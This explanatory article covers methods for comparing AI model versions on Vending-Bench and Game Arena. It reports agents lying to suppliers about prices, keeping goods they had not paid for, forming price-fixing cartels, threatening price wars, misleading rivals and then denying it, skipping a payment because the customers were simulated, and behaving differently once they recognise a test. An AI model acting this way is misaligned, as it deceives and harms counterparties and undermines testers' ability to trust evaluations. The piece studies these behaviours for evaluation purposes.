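Honesty may not explain the lower balance. Opus 4.8 earned much more when Andon Labs had it reason less. At the highest reasoning setting, it filled its working memory faster and had to summarize its notes more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost useful information each time.

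OpenAI's models provide better evidence that a model can earn well without lying. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol was also the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it kept goods it had never paid for. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 without lying.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

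This rule avoids treating honest mistakes as lies, but it can distort a comparison between versions. A version that summarizes its notes more often may have fewer true figures in view, so fewer of its false statements will count as lies. A tester can check for this by also reporting all false statements that helped the model.

### Price cartels in the arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one individually. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the models know that their rivals are AIs but see only human pseudonyms for them.

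Successive versions have competed directly in these games. Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing cartel and recruited all three rivals, including its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

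The older version joined the cartel, but that doesn't show whether it would have started one. To find out, a tester would have to rerun the game with a second copy of Opus 4.5 in place of Opus 4.6 and the same other rivals. In the later games, the rivals changed along with the new model:

| Model and month of report | Rivals | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
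| Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | accepted invitations but started no cartels in five games |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | started every cartel in the same five games |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in the July round | proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | none in four games |

In the May games, Opus 4.8 lost to its predecessor. Customers nearly always chose the cheapest machine, but Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above its rivals' and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped. After agreeing to one cartel, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened other agents with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

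Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 finished behind both rivals in the June games despite starting every cartel. In other simulated businesses, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten, according to Fisher's exact test. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. Even allowing for that, it tried to coordinate more than twice as often.

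The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is too large to put down to chance. If both models formed cartels at the same rate, all six games with cartels would be Opus 5's only once in 210 times. But a cartel needs a willing partner, and neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded. Comparing proposals is fairer, because a model can propose a cartel whatever its rivals are like. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Even so, a model in a price war has more reason to propose a truce than one whose rivals keep their prices high.

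Four games are also too few to show that Opus 5.5 never colludes. A model that colluded in half of all games would form no cartel in four games about 6% of the time.

Results also depend on what a tester counts as deception or collusion. TechFeed notes that days before reports of Opus 5's cartels, Anthropic had described the model as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. The findings are compatible, because models can fix prices without lying to each other. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case that is harder to classify, in which Fable 5 refused a cartel invitation in writing while privately planning to match competitors' prices. Some testers would call that collusion and others ordinary competition, so a fair comparison needs one definition for both versions.

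Cost helps explain the small number of runs. To show that a collusion rate had risen from 40% to 60%, a tester would need about 46 runs per version. A one-year solo run with Opus 5.5 costs $476 in fees, so 46 runs would cost about $22,000. In an arena game, the tester also has to pay for the rivals.

A test that needs less compute is to save a game when an invitation to fix prices arrives, then have each version reply to it 100 times. Both versions then face the same rivals, prices and history. The replies wouldn't show whether either version would have started a cartel or kept to the agreement afterwards.

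### Games in which lying is allowed

Deception can be a legitimate skill in a game. In February 2026, Kaggle, Google's site for machine-learning competitions, added the party game Werewolf to Game Arena, its series of contests between language models. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) explains that a majority of villagers has to identify a few secret werewolves. A werewolf has to lie to win, so a new version that lies more convincingly has become better at that role. It may also have become worse at detecting lies as a villager, and a combined win rate could hide that regression.

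Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* gives each model separate Elo ratings as a werewolf and as a villager. Seven models took part, and each pair played ten matches. A 7–3 score between two versions would be only 1.3 standard errors from even, but the ratings draw on all 60 of a model's matches.

Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* specifies over a hundred matches between every pair of models for Game Arena's chess ranking. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents poker as a test of handling risk, where models have to overcome the luck of the deal. A tester comparing two versions at poker can reduce the effect of that luck by having them play each deal twice with the seats swapped, as Stockfish's developers do with chess openings.

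The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all of Game Arena's rankings after the platform added Werewolf and poker. Both models are from the same generation, and the rankings measure results. The rankings don't directly compare how a new version and its predecessor treat the same frozen opponents.

### Recognizing the test

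Models often realize that Vending-Bench is a simulation, and this can make them behave better or worse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 went ahead with one cartel after concluding that the simulation allowed price coordination, but rejected another because it was probably against the rules.

Two versions can behave differently just because one recognizes the test more often. Suppose both versions collude in 80% of runs in which they recognize the simulation and in 20% of runs in which they don't. If the old version recognizes it in 25% of runs and the new one in 75%, their collusion rates will be 35% and 65%. The new version looks much worse, even though both would collude at the same rate if they recognized the simulation equally often.

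A tester can reduce this problem by grouping runs by whether the model's written reasoning mentions a simulation, then comparing the versions within each group. The grouping will be imperfect, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

The reasons a model gives can also change while its behaviour stays the same. Andon Labs found that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected collusion on ethical grounds, whereas Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse unethical actions because of the possible consequences. Counting cartels would not distinguish these refusals, but if the written reasons are accurate, Opus 4.8 would be more likely to collude where it expected no punishment.

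Lukas Petersson, the founder of Andon Labs, has also pointed to reports from Anthropic that models change their behaviour when they recognize a simulation. According to AI Engineer (2026), this is one reason Andon Labs now has models run real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Misconduct in a real business can't be excused on the grounds that nobody can be hurt, but each version will meet different customers and suppliers, which makes comparisons between versions less controlled.

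### Recognizing a relative

A new version might also cooperate more readily with its predecessor than with an unrelated model. The arena's pseudonyms hide a rival's name but not its writing style. Two related models may reach the same price even without recognizing each other, because they reason alike, and a tester could mistake this for an agreement.

The arena results don't show whether models collude more readily with models from the same family. In the June games, Opus 4.8 accepted cartel invitations from Fable 5, another Claude model, while GPT-5.5 never did. This is consistent with a preference for models from the same family, but GPT-5.5 may refuse all cartels. Opus 4.6 had recruited Gemini 3 Pro as well as Opus 4.5, so belonging to the same family was not necessary for collusion.

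A tester could separate these explanations by writing one invitation in neutral language and sending it to the new version with the sender identified as its predecessor, identified as a model from a different developer, or left unidentified. If the new version accepted more often only when the sender was identified as its predecessor, it would be favouring an earlier version of itself. To test whether the new version recognises its predecessor's style, the tester would leave the sender unidentified and use invitations written by the different models, matched for the terms they offered.
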